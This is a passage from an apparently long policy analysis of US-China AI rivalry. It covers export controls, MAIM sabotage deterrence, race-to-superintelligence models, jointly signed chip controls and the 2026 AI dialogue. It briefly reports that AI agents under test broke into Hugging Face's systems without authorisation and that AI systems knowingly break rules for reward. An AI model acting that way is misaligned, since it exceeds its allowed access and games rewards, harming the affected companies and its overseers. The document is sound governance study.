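New mines and refineries take longer. Perpetua Resources began work on an antimony and gold mine in Idaho in October 2025 but did not expect to produce anything before 2028. A gallium plant planned in Western Australia, with American, Japanese and Australian support, would produce about 100 tonnes a year, roughly a tenth of world output.

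Japan's experience suggests that dependence on imported rare earths declines slowly. Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months in 2010 during a dispute over islands, although Beijing denied imposing an embargo. Japan responded by financing an Australian mining company, stockpiling rare earths and using less of them. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports was about 90 per cent at the time and still about 60 per cent a decade later.

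Stockpiles could weaken China's leverage over gallium within a few years, while its leverage over some rare earths could last much longer. The United States may keep its lead in the best chips longer still, but China could make do with larger numbers of weaker chips. Neither government can be sure whose exposure will fall faster. A party that expects its leverage to shrink has some reason to use it early, just as a declining power has some reason to fight early. But using it encourages the other side to look harder for substitutes.

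Governments can also look for new chokepoints. On 30 November 2026 China announced export controls, in force from 29 December, on certain robots and their parts. The official reason, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), is that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). But most buyers were researchers and other robot makers, so losing access to the robots would harm the United States far less than losing access to magnets.

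### Temporary calm over minerals

China's decision to extend its suspension of mineral restrictions after the new chip rule is the best evidence of real restraint. China could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, since the restrictions return by default, like the UN sanctions under the Iran snapback.

One explanation is that Beijing still fears what Washington could do in return. Other explanations rest on causes that may soon disappear. Xi wants stable relations before the Communist Party's congress in October 2027, and he appears to be counting on his rapport with Trump. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, and recognised that American agencies have "different practices", according to The Straits Times. But the Commerce Department says it issued the chip rule at the direction of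 the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the rule was more than one agency's practice. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further.

The chip rule also shows that China's leverage did not deter the United States from withholding more. The US government may have expected China to hold back, or valued the damage to Chinese AI development more than it feared another mineral ban. Either way, only China showed restraint in November, at least over chips and minerals.

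The calm is therefore temporary. The parties renew the truce for a couple of months at a time, it depends partly on two leaders, and both governments are working to escape the dependence that supports it. Peace could still hold if both sides' dependence declined fairly equally, as in the table's third row, but the truce does not limit how fast either side may find substitutes.

Relations worsened again in the days after the extension. On 25 November Washington proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). Five days later Washington warned American companies that Beijing was trying to stop them from finding other suppliers. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected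 the warning and accused the US communications regulator of taking more than 20 measures against China since Busan.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. China's suspensions end before then, so Beijing will have to decide whether to renew them before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

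## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Export controls can slow a rival's AI project by depriving it of chips, but a government could also attack the project itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this possibility already lets the leading AI powers deter one another, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

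### The case for MAIM

If only one state had superintelligence, it could speed up all its weapons research at once. It might learn to find its rivals' nuclear submarines, or build a missile defence that no retaliation could penetrate. A state that lost control of such a system would endanger every country, including itself. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival's project threatens a state's survival whether the project succeeds or goes wrong, so no great power would just wait for the result.

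*Superintelligence Strategy* treats fully automated AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion", as the most important activity to deter. In a recursion, AI systems would design their own successors without human researchers. In the paper's example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The paper predicts that people would lose control of a recursion that runs at full speed.

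States would respond to such a project in steps, starting with espionage and escalating through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want rivals to discuss these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also want rivals to put large data centres far from cities.

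Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states not to harden their AI projects against attack. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it. Even rumours of fortification might alarm a rival, so they recommend formal understandings against it, modelled on the ABM Treaty. They would have states protect AI models from well-financed terrorists but not from the most capable states' top-priority operations.

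Companies may find this advice hard to follow, because security against theft also protects against sabotage. An understanding not to harden projects against sabotage would, like the ABM Treaty, be safest while the defences it ruled out remained impractical.

### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes MAIM as pre-emption. A state disables a project that it sees as an imminent threat, before the project is finished and without anyone having attacked. Under mutual assured destruction, which the name MAIM recalls, a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, so it needs weapons that can survive a first strike. MAIM does not need such weapons. The conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, however, refers to a "retaliatory response".

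MAIM relies mainly on denial. It is closer to preventive than to pre-emptive action because the saboteur fears what its rival may be able to do later. Hendrycks and Khoja can call the threat imminent only if superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming advantage almost at once.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in the hope that it will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify better. The strategy ends with a slow, jointly supervised recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, and an agreement to share the benefits. Sabotage is meant to give rivals a temporary period of calm in which they can negotiate durable restraint.

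### Watching a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can watch each other's AI work well enough for threats of sabotage to deter them. He argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. A state monitoring American progress would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories that are developing advanced models, some of them at several sites. Spies who monitor a project can also steal from it, so the state being watched may not tolerate them.

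A state that misjudges a rival's AI project may fall under the rival's domination if the project is dangerous, or start a conflict if it is harmless. Even good intelligence can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance. If intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the other 95, they will flag about 14 projects, of which nine or ten are harmless.

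Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a rival's project is still hard to see, and a state that expects to escape detection has little reason to hold back.

They also argue that the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept inspections. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it needs inspections to detect the crossing. The state could instead threaten something visible, such as data centres in general or targets unrelated to AI, but he considers this close to blackmail. Their argument therefore holds for a future regime with inspections, but does not support the claim that MAIM is already in place.

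### What a sabotaged state loses

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at the think tank RAND, object that a state has little reason to stop voluntarily, because stopping has essentially the same result as being attacked, the "loss of the program" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). In the deterrence condition introduced earlier, this makes k, the loss from a failed advance, close to zero, so denial deters only if it is almost certain to succeed.

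Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually cause only delay. Developers can go back to an earlier version of a model, and even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but did not stop it. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

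High stakes make it more likely that a credible threat of sabotage will fail to deter. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, which loses 5 if its attempt fails. Only a chance of failure above 100/105, or about 95 per cent, will deter it. Suppose also that its rival would lose 100 if the project succeeded and has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. The rival then has reason to attack if it would lose less than 90 by doing so. Its threat is credible, but a 90 per cent chance of failure is too low to deter the state, so the state proceeds and the rival attacks.

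Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Sabotage would slow the project and force its owner to spend money on protection. A state that pressed on despite repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, and others could then justify stronger measures. These are real benefits, but they support only the weaker claim that sabotage can delay a rival, not that the threat of sabotage keeps rivals from trying.

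Escalating to wider attacks could restore deterrence. If failure then meant a loss of 100 instead of 5, a 50 per cent chance of failure would be enough. But such attacks punish the rival as well as blocking its project, and the retaliation they provoke might raise the saboteur's own losses above 90. The threat would then be severe enough to deter, but no one would have reason to believe it.

### A red line that may come too late

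Abecassis also argues that fully automated research is almost the last point at which a rival could react, and that recursive self-improvement might move too fast for anyone to recognise it and respond. Automation advances gradually, so a state could approach that point in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

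Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They add that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that line by shutting down the power grid. This shows that vague threats can work, but a national blackout is a single event that everyone would notice, and the automation of research involves no such event.

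The dispute is about breakout time, here meaning the time from the start of automated research until a rival can no longer block the advantage it brings. Suppose that when automated research starts, superintelligence is ten years away at the ordinary pace of research, and that a rival needs three months to notice, decide and act. A tenfold speedup would cut the ten years to one, which leaves the rival enough time, but a hundredfold speedup would cut them to about five weeks, which does not.

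Evidence from 2026 narrows this uncertainty only a little. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They cite a 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI agents can automate part of the training of other models. If agents already do much of the work, the change to full automation is harder to see from outside, and less progress remains to be made after it.

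But partial automation is a poor guide to the speed of full automation. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go five times as fast. At 95 per cent, it would go 20 times as fast. A rival that still assumed the fivefold speedup could overestimate the breakout time by a factor of four. Chip shortages or slow experiments could also hold research back, even if AI did all the work.

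A state must also turn its discoveries into power. A cyberweapon would not need factories, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that even a missile defence designed by a superintelligence might have to wait for factories to build it, which would give rivals more time and something to observe.

### Attacks that fail or escalate

Nuclear retaliation is credible because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the attacker is known and enough weapons survive to strike back. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that attacks on AI projects lack these features. The victim might rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. It might also deter the attack by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk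 of nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues, citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over apparently harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Even so, they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

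Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics judge a policy of pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage stops a project even if nobody knows who did it. They also consider AI projects easy targets at present, because data centres are huge and hot and most laboratories have very lax security.

Their escalation ladder requires attribution, although they are right that denial does not. A limited attack can serve as a warning only if the victim recognises it as an attack and knows who carried it out. AI agents may make this harder. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on this incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. A government whose project suffered such an intrusion might blame a rival.

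Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on escalation is weaker. They attribute the danger to the race itself, which may be correct, but a leader deciding whether to order an attack still has to weigh the likely response. If Rendall and colleagues are right, that leader will be most willing to attack once a rival's progress is unmistakable, when little breakout time may remain.

### The "suicide region"

A severe enough shared danger might be expected to restrain both sides without any sabotage. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In his model, two states race to deploy an AI worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser. Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes damage D to each state. Deploying first is worth

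πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and letting the rival go first is worth

−(1 − π)D.

The damage is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π.

Suppose that I is 8, π is 0.8 and D is 100. A state prefers to go first once V exceeds 10, but deployment is worth more than zero only if V exceeds 35. When V is between 10 and 35, each state would deploy to avoid coming second, even though it expected to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 60 while the lower one stays at 10, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

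Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits can expect peace. Waiting then has a payoff of zero, and as the damage increases, the prize that would justify a first strike rises, here from 35 to 60.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. Let q be the probability that it does. A state then prefers to deploy only if V exceeds

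(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π.

| Chance that the rival deploys (q) | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 15 |
| 60% | 20 | 30 |
| 0% | 35 | 60 |

Greater damage discourages deployment in every row except the first. Tan justifies his assumption by saying that he models a race already under way. He contrasts his work with a 2025 RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which is about the choice that states face before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

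The assumption also leaves out blocking power. If a state has a 64 per cent chance of detecting and stopping its rival's project, as in the first example of the deterrence condition, q falls from 100 to 36 per cent and the threshold rises from 10 to 26. If sabotage is reliable, fear of a catastrophe could therefore restrain both sides again. This is a better argument for MAIM than the comparison with nuclear retaliation, but it too depends on each state being able to see what its rival is doing.

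Tan identifies two further dangers. The first is that if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, a larger potential catastrophe gives it more reason to hurry. With π at 0.8 for its own system and 0.75 for the rival's, the threshold in the first example falls from 10 to 3.75. The second is that better monitoring, which reassures both sides while neither is close to deployment, may lead a state to rush out an unsafe system when it sees its rival about to finish. The inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend could have this effect late in a race.

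Sharing the prize would help in both situations. In the first example, guaranteeing the loser about 42 per cent of the value would raise the threshold from 10 to 60, the point at which deployment benefits the two states jointly. But the commitment problem would also apply to the promise to share.

### The race as a trust dilemma

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the stag hunt. If superintelligence promises decisive power, racing towards it invites war and increases the risk of losing control of it, so both states would do better to hold back together, and each races only because it expects the other to.

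This fits the suicide region closely. Suppose V is 20 in the example where D is 100. Deploying is worth −12 on average, while waiting is worth −20 times the probability that the rival deploys. A state does better to wait if it thinks the rival's probability of deploying is below 60 per cent, and to deploy if it thinks the probability is above that. Restraint and racing can therefore both be stable.

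The same is true for any prize between 10 and 35. At 40, a state would deploy even if it were sure its rival would wait, because deploying would be worth 4 and mutual restraint would be worth nothing. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not be enough to stop it. Katzke and Futerman's claim therefore holds only if leaders consider the catastrophe bad enough relative to the prize, so a leader who expects world dominance and dismisses the risk of losing control is not in a trust dilemma.

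Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They advise the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. In the example, a race that neither side wanted could begin if American leaders wrongly believed that China was more than 60 per cent likely to deploy.

### How a leading state could show restraint

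Hendrycks and Khoja assume that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could earn some of that trust. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy.

A promise the United States makes today may not hold, for two reasons. AI may make the country so powerful that penalties which matter now, such as a damaged reputation, no longer do. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones.

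Many sacrifices meant to show a state's sincerity would prove little. Such a sacrifice is normally convincing because an insincere state would refuse to make it. But an aggressive state on its way to dominance has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would make the same sacrifice and break its word later. Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements where a state gets back what it gave up only if it keeps its word. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it attacked. But even a very large deposit might seem small compared with world dominance.

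The United States could also try to make domination impossible by building AI systems that lack the necessary capabilities or refuse to help. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Other countries would also need proof that no secret system existed, and even a harmless-looking system might help invent weapons. More modestly, American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that set out how their models should behave.

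Reassurance looks more useful if the rival is unsure how great the danger is. Suppose that Chinese leaders would risk war only if they saw more than an 8 per cent chance of American domination. They think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give one country decisive power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it against China. Multiplied together, these give a 10 per cent chance of domination. If reassurance halves the chance that the United States would use its power against China, the total falls to 5 per cent, and they would no longer risk war. If they were certain that AI could give decisive power and that the United States would get it first, the same reassurance would only reduce the danger from 40 to 20 per cent, which is still above their threshold.

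Reassurance is therefore likely to work best before one country has a clear lead. It may not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does. But to provide it, the United States would have to give up some secrecy, which would make its own AI project easier to sabotage.

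## Shared control of AI chips

A state's promise to hold back in AI would be easier to believe if the state could not break it alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that might make this possible. Each chip would carry rules about what it may compute, and the rules would change only if several states signed the new version. A state could then block a rival's project by withholding its signature instead of attacking a data centre.

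### Signed rules with an expiry date

A small extra processor, the "guarantee processor", would control what each chip can run. It might, for example, prevent a chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. A sealed enclosure would protect the processor, and the chip would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses how engineers might build both the processor and the enclosure.

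Suppose the United States, China and the European Union are the "approvers", who must all consent to every new rule. During assembly, the manufacturer stores a public key for each approver in the guarantee processor. The processor can use these keys to check the approvers' digital signatures, but nobody can use them to forge one. On 1 January the three approvers sign an update that lasts three months, and chip owners install it. A clock on each chip counts down the three months. If owners have no new update with three valid signatures by the end of March, the chips lock down.

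The expiry date forces owners to install new rules. Without it, a state could keep some of its chips on older, looser rules while its rivals obeyed the new ones. The first versions might last only a month so engineers could correct mistakes quickly. Later versions could last longer.

A state could still leave the arrangement by making AI chips without a guarantee processor, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react. No state currently has the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could deliberately keep it that way.

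Rivals would also have to trust the chips. If they could not agree on a single design, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and a chip would work only if the two processors' outputs matched. Inspectors could test random samples from the factories. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored chips. If only one chip were doctored, they would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, and that chip might be enough to steal a powerful model.

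### How expiry widens the veto

Because the rules expire, any approver can eventually stop every chip by refusing to renew them. If the rules had no expiry date, an approver could veto only new rules, and the chips would keep running under the old ones. The approvers therefore need one another's consent to keep the chips running, just as the Greek Cypriots needed Turkish Cypriot votes to renew taxes that were about to lapse.

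Shared control creates a risk of hold-up. Suppose state A would lose 50 in a lock-down and state B would lose 20. B can demand trade concessions in return for its signature, although A may doubt that B would accept a loss of 20.

If B has secretly freed its own chips from the rules, a lock-down does B no harm and may even help it, because A's chips stop while B's keep running. B may therefore refuse to sign whatever A offers. B is then like NTP, the patent owner with no products to lose. Even without a lock-down, B could use its veto to block an update that would fix the flaw it had found.

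### Ways to avoid a lock-down

Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the current rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones. It is difficult to decide how many signatures an extension should need. If one is enough, a state could publicly sign new, stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. If an extension needs many signatures, a few approvers can withhold theirs to demand concessions from the others.

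With five approvers, the choices are as follows.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Smallest group that can secretly keep the old rules | Smallest group that can force a lock-down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two group sizes always add up to six, so a rule that makes one abuse harder makes the other easier. If the United States and China were the only approvers, either one state alone could secretly extend the old rules, or one state alone could shut down every chip.

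Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, which would expose a secret extension. But a government could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and run them in a hidden data centre. Another idea is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so the approver cannot sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

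A second remedy is a baseline of permitted computing. When the rules expired, the chips would switch to a stricter set of rules instead of stopping. Small clusters could still run anything, and larger ones could run models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. In the example, this might reduce A's loss from 50 to 15, which would also reduce the concessions that B could extract. But A would still be unable to do advanced AI research while a state with freed chips continued its own. The baseline would also be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

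The third remedy is to replace unanimity with voting. If new rules need seven votes out of ten, a state with three votes cannot block them alone. The others could then slow a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, or press it to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block a change, which would restore their vetoes. They might accept fewer if they were unsure who would be in the minority.

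The approvers could also stop forcing updates on owners, who would then install only the updates that loosened the rules. That would keep any approver from threatening a lock-down. But the first rules would have to be very strict, because nobody could tighten them later or make owners fix flaws in them.

### The case for accepting the veto

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that states might choose to keep the veto over all use. Advanced AI could endanger everyone, so it may be fair to require every major state's consent to its development. This would be easier to accept if the veto applied only to research chips, while chips running existing services stayed on the baseline.

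They do not expect states to use such a veto regularly. It would be meant to give a lagging state some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare this to a less explosive version of MAIM, since refusing to sign is less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre.

The leading state has the least reason to agree to shared control. It might prefer to promise that its AI will never threaten another state's survival, for example by undermining that state's nuclear deterrent. Because of the commitment problem, a state that is behind may not want to rely on this promise, and Aarne and Petrie expect such states to press for stronger guarantees while they still have bargaining power.

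### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival states would keep such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1. If either state breaks it, both race to develop AI. The race ends in catastrophe, which is worth 0, with probability P(doom). Otherwise one state wins and gets U(W), and the other gets 0. P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

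Breaking the agreement first is therefore worth

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D).

A state does better to keep the agreement if this is less than 1, which means that

P(W|D) < 1 / [U(W)(1 − P(doom))].

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The right-hand side is then 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a state would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning before cheating was worthwhile. They think the chips could reveal cheating quickly enough to make such odds unlikely.

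| Value of winning, U(W) | Risk of catastrophe, P(doom) | P(W\|D) must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |

The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2, the first state to cheat needs only slightly better than even odds of winning. If it is worth more than about 2.2, a state would rather race even with no head start. Aarne and Petrie justify a value of 1.5 for winning as a compromise between states that care little for further gains and states that value every extra bit of territory and wealth equally. For the second type, winning might be worth anywhere from 2 to 10. Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring world dominance may well be closer to that type.

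The 10 per cent risk is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher in an unrestricted race. But the model needs the leaders' own estimate, which may be much lower.

If a catastrophe is likely enough, racing is not justified even when victory is certain. Under the model's own inequality, this is true when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third if winning is worth 1.5. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/U(W), which would be two thirds. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2.

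Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

Suspicion also matters, because this game is a stag hunt. Suppose each state has an even chance of winning if both cheat at once. With the numbers from the main example, and a 60 per cent chance of winning for a state that cheats first, each state does better to keep the agreement unless it thinks its rival is more than 58 per cent likely to cheat. If cheating first gives a 70 per cent chance of winning, the agreement still meets the stability condition, but this threshold falls to 17 per cent.

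### Enforced rules or verification alone

States could instead use the chips only for verification. The guarantee processor would then prove what a chip had computed without restricting what it could compute. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable, even though any state could abandon it overnight.

Verification can deter cheating better than enforced rules because rivals could abandon it as quickly as the cheater. If one state cheated, the others could use their own unrestricted chips as soon as they noticed, so the cheater's lead would be small. Under enforced rules, a state that evaded the restrictions would face rivals whose chips were still restricted. Suppose the first state to cheat has a 60 per cent chance of winning under verification and an 85 per cent chance under enforced rules. In the main example, cheating is then worth 0.81 under verification,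 which is too little to make it worthwhile, and about 1.15 under enforced rules, which is enough.

This comparison leaves out how hard it is to bypass enforced rules. A state that had to open and alter each chip by hand could free only a few at a time, and others might notice, whereas a software flaw could let it free a very large number at once. Rivals cannot know which kind of weakness someone will find, and Aarne and Petrie think this uncertainty alone might stop states from signing.

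Verification also has a drawback. If the agreement collapsed, every state would have large numbers of chips ready for work the agreement had forbidden, and the resulting race could be unusually dangerous. In the model, this danger discourages cheating and so makes collapse less likely. If the risk of catastrophe rose from 10 to 25 per cent, cheating under verification would be worth only 0.68.

Enforced rules would be safer if breakout time were only hours, but Aarne and Petrie did not find this plausible in 2025.

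### Inspections that reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers that state, and that often no level of monitoring does both. They find this problem in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN inspections for banned weapons in Iraq to eavesdrop on the services that protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings.

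AI projects have the same problem, because an inspector who can see how a rival trains its models may copy the methods or learn where to attack. With a guarantee processor, a state could prove that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model or the data. Aarne and Petrie stress that the chip's owner would always know what it was proving and could refuse.

The chips would not remove the trade-off altogether. Someone would still have to register chip factories and large data centres and look for secret ones, and an attacker could use the register of data centres to choose targets.

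### Sharing technology in return for restraint

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager consider a bargain like the one behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this bargain, states without a dangerous technology agree not to develop it and receive some of its peaceful benefits in return.

In the stability model, such benefits make the agreement more valuable to the state that receives them. Raising that value from 1 to 1.2 raises the limit on P(W|D) in the main example from 0.74 to 0.89. But the shared technology may also help the recipient in a race. If it raises the recipient's chance of winning from 60 to 90 per cent, the agreement becomes less stable despite the benefits. Something similar happened with nuclear technology in 1974, when India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty,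 tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Jointly controlled chips might reduce this danger. The recipient could run a shared model privately on its own chips, but could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. The chips could also prevent the supplier from withdrawing the model later, so the recipient would not have to fear another hold-up.

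The leading state may also need concessions to accept an agreement. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a race is worth 1.08 to it in the main example, slightly more than an equal agreement. Its rival's concessions would have to raise the agreement's value to the leading state above 1.08.

### How much of the hardware exists

Some components are already in commercial use. Nvidia's recent AI chips can prove to a remote user which firmware they are running, and by December 2025 the company had developed optional software that lets customers check where their chips are. Ammann's *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes other proposals that would be simpler than jointly signed rules, including chips that need a licence to operate and chips that cannot join large clusters.

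These features fall far short of giving rival states joint control. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security features are usually designed against weaker attackers than a hostile government, and that tamper-proof enclosures are especially hard to verify. In April 2025, when they wrote, the complete system was still a proposal. AI chips made without it would remain in use for years, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them.

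Distrust may be as great an obstacle as engineering. A chip that locks down when its rules expire has a built-in "kill switch", and Nvidia has argued publicly against building these into chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The United States and China took a much smaller step in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council used almost the same words, but wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term.

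The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to talk and to set up a channel, but not to limit the training or use of AI. Neither gained any power to block the other's work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without authorisation. A quick explanation could keep a government from mistaking such an accident for sabotage, but it may also reveal a weakness in the sender's AI systems or the victim's defences.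 This is a small-scale version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and Triolo expects the incident channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen nine days later included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

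On 20 November Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. Even a written commitment would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

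## AI companies and the bodies that oversee them

Any guardrails that Trump and Xi agree on would have to bind the companies that build AI. Those companies already have overseers. For example, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could dismiss the company's chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

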